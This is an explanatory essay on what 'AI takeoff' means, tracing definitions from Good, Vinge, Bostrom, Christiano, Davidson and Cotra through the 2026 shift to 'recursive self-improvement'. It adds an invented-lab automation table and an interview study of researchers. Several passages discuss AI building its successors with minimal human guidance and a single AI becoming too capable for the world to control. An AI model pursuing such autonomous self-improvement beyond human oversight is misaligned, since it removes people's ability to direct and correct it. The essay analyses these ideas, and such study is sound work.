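# AI takeoff as the onset of AI self-improvement: what the term means and where the line falls

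## What does it mean to say that AI takeoff has begun?

AI takeoff is the point at which artificial intelligence begins to improve itself. From then on, AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help more than their predecessors did. Kahn (2025), in the *Fortune* column *Past the event horizon?*, called takeoff a term of art in AI circles and defined it as "the moment AI begins to self-improve." The LessWrong Wiki's older entry, *AI takeoff*, similarly describes a future point at which AI becomes considerably more powerful, probably by improving itself.

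Other writers use "takeoff" to mean a period of time. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, describes it as the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI capable enough to control the fate of civilization. These writers mostly argue about how fast takeoff will go, whereas the onset definition raises the question of when it starts.

That problem came up in public in June 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started." Later in the essay he granted that scientists working faster with AI tools is different from an AI autonomously updating its own code, and he called the situation a "larval version of recursive self-improvement." Both statements can be true only if a very early and partial kind of self-improvement counts as the start of takeoff. The definition leaves that open, and looking at how companies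 build these systems and where they use AI in the work helps explain why.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. A report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy sets the bar at AI that could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Defining takeoff as the onset of AI self-improvement requires neither level. The statistician I. J. Good's classic 1965 argument for runaway machine improvement did start from a machine better than people at everything, but an AI that is useless at law or medicine could still improve AI if it were good at AI development.

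### How companies build AI systems

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

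Developers build a new model in stages. Researchers begin with ideas, such as a change to the model's internal design or a new source of training data. They or their colleagues write the code for an idea and run an experiment, usually on a small model, to see whether it helps. Experiments use compute, the processing capacity of specialized chips. Compute is expensive and scarce, so every experiment takes the place of another, and it is very valuable to guess well which ones to run. The ideas that work go into a large training run, which adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. For frontier models, this run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Developers then refine the model with further training, test it, and put it to use, often inside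 the company first.

Much of the testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model gets an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Anthropic reports that models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores on it in two years. Developers call such a benchmark saturated. It can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, which makes it hard to use benchmarks to see whether progress is speeding up.

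A developer who wants a stronger model can train it with more compute or can find software that gets more out of the same compute. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures software efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, a lab that kept the same chips for those seven years would have ended with 700 times its original effective compute, and a lab that increased its chips tenfold would have ended with 7,000 times. The measure is rough, because some software improvements help only in very large training runs, and a test based on an old, small model will miss them.

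The distinction matters for takeoff because the two factors respond at different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that new chips depend on factories and construction projects that take years, whereas a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued that software improvements alone might make AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware.

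A 700-fold gain in seven years is also exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. The gain amounts to a little over nine doublings, or an average of one about every nine months. (Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate for training efficiency, a doubling roughly every four and a half months, so even the ordinary pace is uncertain by a factor of two.) Exponential growth does not prove that takeoff has begun, because an industry that hires more researchers and buys more chips every year can sustain a constant percentage rate without help from its own products. If a feedback loop were getting stronger, the doublings themselves would come faster. That has happened with the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, for which Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, down from seven.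 But a larger flow of money and chips could have the same effect, so the shorter doubling time does not establish that a feedback loop is responsible.

### The loop, one round at a time

Suppose a company has a model that is good only at writing short pieces of code. Its researchers hand over some of their coding and use the few hours a week they save to run more experiments, so the next model comes out somewhat earlier or better than it otherwise would have. That model can write longer programs and help find out why an experiment failed, so the researchers hand over more work, and the model after that benefits even more from AI help. If this cycle continues and nothing blocks it, AI eventually does all the work of designing its successors.

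When GPT-4 was a current model, the blog Planned Obsolescence described the loop in these terms, noting that researchers were already delegating small tasks to models that could not come close to replacing them. It offered this as a correction to the all-or-nothing picture many people had taken from Good, in which humans do all the AI research until they build a superintelligence, which then does all of it. Takeoff would be easy to date if it happened that way.

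The record since then supports this. Anthropic's account of its own history includes no single day on which the work passed from people to machines. In that account, people did the work by hand from 2021 to 2023, and over the next two years they copied short snippets from chatbots into their editors. Coding agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, arrived in 2025 and could write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

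Chan and colleagues describe the same mechanism in terms of workforce. Better AI systems enlarge the effective R&D workforce, which then produces still better systems. To estimate how large that workforce could get, they start from OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a fragment of one). On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could generate 20 million researcher-days of work per day, give or take about a factor of ten, while frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate is for a possible future workforce, since it assumes AI that matches human experts at AI research and costs no more to run than current systems.

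Each link in the loop can also fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that better performance on general tasks may not help with the particular activities that hold research back, and that more research output may not yield better systems. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where human review became the new bottleneck as AI wrote more of the company's code. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the overall pace.

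### An invented lab

A hypothetical lab needs 20 months of research to prepare each new model, then three months to train it. The research consists of many tasks of equal length, which people do one after another. Over several generations of models, AI takes over 10% of these tasks, then 50%, then 90%. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume AI finishes its share instantly.

| Share of research tasks done by AI | Months of human research | Months of training | Months per new model | Pace compared with no AI |
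|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 3 | 23 | 1.0× |
| 10% | 18 | 3 | 21 | 1.1× |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 1.8× |
| 90% | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.6× |

At which step did takeoff begin?

The line could be drawn where AI does 10% of the work, because AI is then already contributing to its own successor, which is literally what "begins to improve itself" describes. But this saves two months out of 23, about what a lab might gain from a few good hires, and "takeoff" seems too dramatic a word for that. Someone might prefer 50%, where AI does as much of the work as people do, but the pace doesn't change in any special way there, since going from 10% to 50% saves eight months and so does going from 50% to 90%.

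At 90% the lab is producing models more than four times as fast as it used to, which an outsider would surely notice, but the remaining 10% may matter most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up. If the invented lab's last 10% consists of choices like these, the work would stop without the staff, and a strict reader could say that the AI is not improving *itself*. On that reading, takeoff begins only at 100%, when the cycle drops from five months to three.

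The definition is compatible with all of these answers, and more detail about the lab would not necessarily help choose between them. The table doesn't show how much better each new model is than the last. If the easy ideas run out, the lab may release models every five months that hardly differ. The table also doesn't show why AI's share went up. Each model may have made the next one possible, or the lab may have kept buying chips and would have reached 90% anyway. Two labs could therefore have identical tables even if one had a powerful feedback loop and the other had almost none.

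The percentages also depend on what is counted. Chan and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code had passed 80% by May 2026, while the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. On the invented lab's scale, Anthropic is close to the 90% stage by the first measure and somewhere between 10% and 50% by the second. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains part of the difference in a note on Anthropic's coding figures, writing that eight times more code does not mean eight times more research because coding is only part of the job.

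### What the definition leaves open

This still leaves open what counts as self-improvement. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI helps build better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, writers have used the term inconsistently. At the loose end, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly everything. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software, but few people would say that AI takeoff began with chip-design software. At the strict end, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It is also unclear what the "self" is, since the model in the invented lab helps people make a different model rather than altering itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats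 the whole R&D process as the thing that improves, including the steps for generating, evaluating, training and deploying successors, so a lab full of people could still qualify.

The bare definition of takeoff, that AI has begun to improve AI, doesn't specify how strong the feedback loop must be. The loop can fade out, keep progress going at a steady percentage rate, or make progress accelerate with no additional people or chips. All three satisfy the definition, but only the last resembles what most people mean by takeoff.

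The percentages in the invented lab were given, but real ones come from inside companies that have commercial reasons to keep them private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether takeoff has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated. Outside evaluation has started, but it is limited. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had high-level access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material was open to several plausible interpretations even for the people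 who saw it.

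## How is the word used in AI circles, and what else has it meant?

People with full access to an AI company's records could still disagree about whether takeoff has begun, because they don't all mean the same thing by the word. For most of its history the word has come with an adjective, as people argued about hard and soft takeoff and then about fast and slow takeoff. All four adjectives describe how quickly something happens, but writers differ on what that something is and when it starts. AI Impacts, which researches questions about the future of AI, notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are "generally ambiguous."

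### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and "foom"

Futurists were talking about takeoff by 2001. Jones (2001), in *how shall the singularity take off?*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, quoted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model of the singularity." (The singularity is a hypothetical time when technological change becomes too fast or too alien to foresee.) Jones thought hard takeoff was perhaps the best-known model and wondered whether anyone could write equations for the alternatives. In April 2002, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: singularity logic loop*, quoted a message describing the hardest takeoff its writer had heard of, in which an AI writes all the necessary software in the last few minutes before the singularity. Early discussions of takeoff therefore included AI self-improvement, but the word described how the singularity would arrive.

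A few years later, after Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* had made "singularity" popular, the technologist Brad Templeton proposed saying "The Takeoff" instead, in *Better word than "singularity"*. He reasoned that leaving the ground with a sudden acceleration was close to what people were trying to express, and that they already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. His proposal would have made a word for how the event arrives into a name for the event itself, a use much nearer to the onset definition.

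The vocabulary became fixed in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the main topics as the likelihood of hard takeoff, the need for a theory of how to make AI friendly, and the future of AGI, whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software) and recursive self-improvement. "Foom" is an onomatopoeic word for hard takeoff. The two met for a live debate in June 2011, and Hanson wrote about the subject again in 2014.

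Yudkowsky argued that a single AI could quickly become too capable for the rest of the world to control. Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people build on one another's inventions over decades or centuries, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. They disagreed at least as much about where the growth would happen as about how fast. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a 2020 catalogue of rival definitions, warns that Hanson did not expect slow growth. In a 2008 article that Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Hanson suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might come to double in "somewhere from a week to a month."

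Yudkowsky used recursive self-improvement to explain a hard takeoff, not to define it. The ebook of his debate with Hanson has separate essays called "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff," and he later suggested that a hard takeoff could happen without recursive self-improvement. In this older usage, a takeoff could occur even if people made every improvement themselves, which the onset definition rules out.

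The LessWrong Wiki distinguished soft from hard takeoff by duration. An AGI in a soft takeoff improves itself over years or decades, and in a hard takeoff it expands within minutes, days or months. Yet the same entry begins by calling takeoff a point in the future. Kahn also used the word in both senses in 2025, defining takeoff as a moment and then placing Altman in the slow, or at least "slowish," takeoff camp. A moment can't be slow, so "slow" must describe the period that follows it.

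### Takeoff as a span of time

The best-known definition of takeoff as an interval comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence and ends at strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellectual abilities of present-day humanity. In calendar time, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He chose these ranges based on what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments could react and developers could test systems of gradually increasing power, while a takeoff lasting a few days would leave almost no time for either. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

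Bostrom also described a separate point called crossover, after which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by others' work on it. In the book's illustration, crossover comes between human level and superintelligence. Crossover is the closest Bostrom comes to the onset sense, but it is a much higher threshold, because an AI can contribute to its own improvement long before it contributes most of it.

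*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading guide to that chapter, uses Google to show that a product can contribute to its own improvement and still be far from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees search the web for only a couple of minutes a day, or about 0.5% of their working time. The faster search saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement about 0.05% faster, which is too small a gain for anyone to notice. To reach crossover, Google would have to supply nearly everything its staff rely on, perhaps driving their cars and organizing their thoughts, so that a 10% improvement in its services made the staff close to 10% more productive.

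The guide also compares two imaginary projects that start at the same size, a tenth of the world's, and grow at the same pace. One supplies all of its own inputs, and the other begins with most of its help coming from outside. The first runs away much sooner and more abruptly because each gain goes straight back into its inputs, whereas the second's gains at first add little to the outside help it already had. This makes crossover more useful for dating a takeoff than the first trace of self-improvement. But the guide doubts Bostrom's argument that an AI project would reach crossover quickly, because the argument depends on assuming either that crossover is close to human level or that growth before it is already explosive.

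Crossover might also come before Bostrom's takeoff starts. One reader in the guide's discussion pointed out that the first program good at improving algorithms needn't be a full AI that can act in the real world. If so, AI could drive most of its own improvement before it reached human level in general, which is where Bostrom's takeoff begins.

### Doublings, tasks and batteries

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the size of the world economy instead. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a fast takeoff, in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a slow one, in which a continuous acceleration is spread across the economy or a large firm. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. The four years have to be over before the one year begins because any year in which output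 doubles also belongs to a four-year stretch in which it at least doubles, assuming the economy isn't shrinking.

Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year. If the world economy grew by 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years and then by 100%, the takeoff would be slow, because output would have more than doubled over the four years before it doubled in one. If growth in the first four years were instead 3%, 3%, 4% and 6%, output would rise by only about 17% before doubling in a single year, and the takeoff would be fast. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would build a slightly worse AI before anyone built an extremely powerful one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the economy.

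AI Impacts looked for historical cases of the more abrupt pattern, in which output doubles over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases were before 3000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was gradual by this test, so "slow" can describe very large changes. The test also allows a third outcome, in which world output never doubles within a year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff."

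Economic growth is easy to measure but may lag far behind the technology. In the takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson noted that AI capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed the effect on GDP. Davidson therefore defines takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ending when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI copies needed to replace the people doing the work.

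Davidson admits that the 20% is "fairly arbitrary." A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. That is a fifth of what was paid for labor, which was roughly half of the world's output of about $100 trillion. It is also hard to measure what percentage of the world's cognitive tasks AI could do.

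To estimate how long this takeoff would last, Davidson first guessed how much more effective compute it would take to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. The best guess was 10,000 times more, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible. Davidson then simulated how quickly developers would close that gap. With human investment alone, closing it took about 12 years. When the simulation let AI automate part of the research and the wider economy, that fell to about five years, and the median over many runs with varied assumptions was about three. Because AI's help cut the time by more than half, the feedback loop is central to this definition, even though Davidson doesn't use it to mark the start of takeoff.

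Davidson thought AI R&D could be much easier to automate than the economy as a whole. If so, AI would already be doing most AI R&D tasks by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, and takeoff, on the onset definition, would have begun long before.

The newest of these measures is progress in physical technology. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, complained in February 2026 that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are very slippery terms, and that it is hard to say how superintelligent a system is without naming things it can do in the world. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics, materials and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar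 year.

People who believe in a fast takeoff expect AI to become vastly superhuman within months, then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. People who believe in a slow takeoff expect the same transformation to take years, because the loop accelerates only as machines take over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could threaten human survival expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down. This disagreement matters because a country with a six-month lead in AI might gain a lead of centuries in weapons if takeoff is fast, but almost no lead if there is no takeoff.

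Cotra's measure would miss the early part of the fastest takeoff. While AI was improving itself through software, physical technology would barely speed up, so someone tracking batteries and spacecraft would see little change until the AI was already far beyond human ability.

| Definition | Start | End | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset sense | AI begins to improve AI | None, since it is a point | None agreed |
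| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level machine intelligence | Strong superintelligence | Calendar time |
| Christiano, 2018 | No fixed start | First doubling of world output within one year | Whether a full four-year doubling came first |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Years between the two |
| Cotra, 2026 | AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in physical technology | No fixed end | Years of old-pace progress per calendar year |

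Other proposals in the 2020 catalogue are harder to fit into such a table. Tobias Baumann suggested watching how quickly autonomous AI's share of the world's economic activity rises, which avoids having to say when AI reaches human level. Eric Drexler treated self-improvement as a continuum, from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself. On a continuum, there may be no particular date on which AI begins to improve itself, which makes the onset definition harder to apply.

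### One history, several verdicts

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice of definition matters. In year 0, AI starts doing a useful share of its developer's research. In year 4 it could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, and in year 7 all of them. Strong superintelligence follows six months later. World output doubles between year 3 and year 7, then doubles again within a year.

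These definitions give the same takeoff three different start years and label it slow, moderate or hard. The onset definition puts the start in year 0. Davidson would put it in year 4 and say the takeoff lasted three years. Bostrom would put it in year 7 and call the takeoff moderate because it took six months. The LessWrong Wiki counts any takeoff that takes months as hard. Christiano would call this takeoff slow because a four-year doubling came first.

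Now suppose two researchers argue in year 2 about whether takeoff has begun. They agree that AI is speeding up research at the company, that it is far from human level and that the world economy is growing at its usual pace. One says takeoff began two years ago, and the other says it is still years away. More evidence wouldn't settle this, since they don't disagree about any fact. (They could of course disagree about the facts as well, and the shared word makes it hard to tell which kind of argument they are having.)

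The same confusion affects arguments about duration. Davidson's takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's best guess was about three years for his own interval and less than one for Bostrom's, so someone who hears "three years" and has Bostrom's definition in mind will expect a much longer wait for superintelligence than Davidson does. The starting point can also vary. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a relatively mild version of it, which makes the takeoff they expect afterward look longer than if they started counting from a more capable system.

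The word "slow" causes the most confusion. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, recalls long assuming that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, when people in Christiano's camp meant a smooth one. A smooth takeoff could bring advanced AI sooner, because developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to AI development until near the end. Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp," or a return to "soft" and "hard."

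In onset terms, Raemon's smooth takeoff means that self-improvement starts early and builds gradually. One reader proposed describing a takeoff as rapid or gradual and its onset as soon or late. This would solve most of the problem, because someone could expect an early onset and a gradual rise without having to call the result slow. Davidson also considered "slow takeoff" a misnomer, and Astral Codex Ten explained why by comparing it to skiing down Mount Everest, where each millimeter of the slope is only a little lower than the last but the descent is still terrifying.

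### How "RSI" took over

Forecasters kept using the interval sense. The *AI 2027* project's takeoff forecast, published in April 2025, sets out four milestones, which Cunningham quotes: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. In that forecast, the superhuman AI researcher had to match the best human AI researcher while being faster, and cheap enough to run in many copies. By December 2025, an updated model from some of the same forecasters required it to be 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents. A forecast of the time between two milestones can therefore change because someone has redefined one of them.

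In 2026, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) replaced "takeoff" in much of its use. Yudkowsky had used the newly popular term in a 2007 chapter about a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. It spread far more widely in June 2026, when Anthropic published an account of how much of the company's development work AI was doing. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the phrase "erupted on social media" after that. OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of RSI in current systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI launched an RSI Lab.

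In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the researcher Lilian Weng had left a startup she co-founded to lead work on RSI at OpenAI, and that a company called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The lab leaders it quotes talk about "the singularity," except for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who prefers "the AI exponential." None of them says "takeoff," though Altman had used the word a year before. The idea was still in use under another name, since Axios describes the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which is almost exactly how Kahn had defined takeoff.

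That month Der Spiegel (2026) wrote that few ideas excited AI experts as much as recursive self-improvement (RSI), and traced the idea back to the "foom" of 2008. One practical reason for the change may be that RSI is something a company can do and hire someone to lead, whereas nobody has a job leading work on takeoff.

Not everyone was convinced. The policy researcher Miles Brundage said he was "not that RSI pilled" compared with others, and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and compute. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw some marketing in Anthropic's report along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs." These objections concern how far or how fast the process will go, so someone could accept them all and still think AI had begun to improve AI.

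Takeoff in the onset sense marks the beginning of a process, but the press mostly used the new term, RSI, for a stage near its end. Axios defined full RSI as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors "with minimal human guidance." Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it could trigger an AI doomsday*, defined it slightly more strictly that September, as an AI building better versions of itself without human guidance, and concluded that it "isn't here yet." That conclusion is compatible with the view that takeoff has started, although few readers would take it that way.

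In passages from June 2026 that Cunningham quotes, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version of RSI, in which an AI is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the labs begin to see a compounding speedup in their own productivity. The prosaic version is close to takeoff in the onset sense, but it requires more, because a speedup compounds only if it leads to further speedup. Someone who says that RSI has or hasn't arrived could mean either version.

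### What AI researchers said when asked

Most of these examples come from people who write or speak in public. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers in private for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and spoke with the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

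The questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether the interviewee expected an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI), what companies would do with such systems and what the risks were. The interviewees used "takeoff," "singularity," "intelligence explosion" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. This suggests the distinctions between definitions matter little in ordinary conversation among researchers. However, the interviewers had supplied a definition of "intelligence explosion," which may have made the answers more alike.

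The study's definition also varied somewhat. One version describes AI improving faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth," and another describes explosive growth beyond human comprehension. Strictly exponential growth needs no feedback loop, so an interviewee who agreed that an intelligence explosion was likely might have been agreeing to something fairly ordinary or to something extreme.

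Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of the research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 interviews included technical reasons for doubting explosive growth, most often limits on compute, which came up in 11. Many interviewees also expected AI to have more trouble coming up with good research ideas, or recognizing them, than carrying out experiments.

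The interviewees divided most clearly between companies and universities. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. A PhD student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Skeptical interviewees replied that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate.

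These counts cannot show how common any view is among AI researchers generally. Only about one in seven of those invited took part. Field and colleagues also found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions, so people who already took the subject seriously were probably overrepresented. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude to sort people's positions for several of the comparisons. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. The study is better evidence of how researchers reason, and some of the most useful disagreements in it are between individuals.

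Two research scientists at frontier companies disagreed about where self-improvement begins. One thought there was a "bootstrapping level" that depended on whether a model could evaluate and rank its own answers. Past that level, human time would no longer be a key limit on progress. The other objected to the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement isn't happening today but will start once somebody gets it working. To this scientist, it seemed much more gradual.

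## How does a takeoff differ from the singularity?

In the onset sense, a takeoff is the start of AI self-improvement, and the singularity would come later, if at all. Writers have used "singularity" for a limit that accelerating progress approaches, or for a horizon past which nobody can foresee anything. People confuse the two terms because the best-known route to a singularity involves machines that improve themselves. The economist Noah Smith, introducing *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a skeptical essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, describes a widespread belief that AI's capabilities will take off and thereby create a singularity. That belief is a prediction about what a takeoff would cause, and it could be false even if AI has already begun to improve itself.

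### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would be left far behind. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

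The argument shows that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long that would take. If each generation improved on the last by a smaller margin, the machines' abilities could level off not far above where they started.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for what might follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced the word to a conversation in which John von Neumann had said that ever faster technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, and used the word more narrowly for the change that would follow once technology created minds greater than human ones. He expected this change to be as large as the step from animals, which often adapt no faster than natural selection can work,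 to humans, who can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

He called this a singularity because it was "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He thought science fiction writers had felt its effect early. They could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable much sooner.

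Ray Kurzweil's singularity is less abrupt. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined it as a future period in which technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based his argument on the "law of accelerating returns", a long exponential trend in biological evolution and then in technology. He argued that people fail to notice such a trend because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In his version, people keep up by merging with their machines.

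### Three schools

By 2007 people were conflating these ideas, and Yudkowsky (2007) separated them into three schools of thought. He associated accelerating change with Kurzweil, the event horizon with Vinge, and the intelligence explosion with Good and himself. For each school, he distinguished a core claim from a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
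| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future without being at least as smart |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, means predicting what the event horizon school considers unpredictable. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take over the research, which the intelligence explosion school denies.

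Takeoff in the onset sense is closest to the intelligence explosion school of thought about the singularity. Yudkowsky stated that school's core claim for minds smarter than the smartest existing humans, but takeoff doesn't require minds that smart.

### A beginning and a horizon

The same events could be a singularity for one observer and not for another, as Kurzweil accepted. He wrote that the change would look like a rupture in history to "unenhanced biological humanity," while people who had merged with their technology would be able to follow it. A takeoff begins when AI starts improving AI, and whether that has happened doesn't depend on the observer, though it may be hard to find out.

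Evidence of a takeoff would come from AI development, if AI's work on the next system made that system better, while evidence of a singularity would come from the wider world, if change became too fast to follow or forecasts stopped working. A takeoff can begin long before a singularity arrives. Axios notes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the labs might take much longer to transform daily life, since companies would still have to redesign their work and governments to build expertise.

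Vinge's definition doesn't fit this contrast perfectly, because it includes a cause as well as an effect. He named the singularity for its effect on our models, but he also called superhuman intelligence its "essence" and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. AI improving AI is only one way to produce that intelligence.

A takeoff can also happen and come to little, for example if AI speeds up AI research for three years and then stops helping. But if progress levels off before anything becomes unforeseeable, there was no singularity, and the forecast of one was wrong. Vinge imagined computer hardware ceasing to improve in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The result would be some very powerful hardware but no runaway improvement. People would probably see this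 as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. Vinge described this scenario as a world that might never see a singularity, rather than one where a singularity had failed.

### Infinitely many doublings in 60 months

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. Kurzweil uses the example of 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero. Whether growth over time has such a point depends on how long the doublings take.

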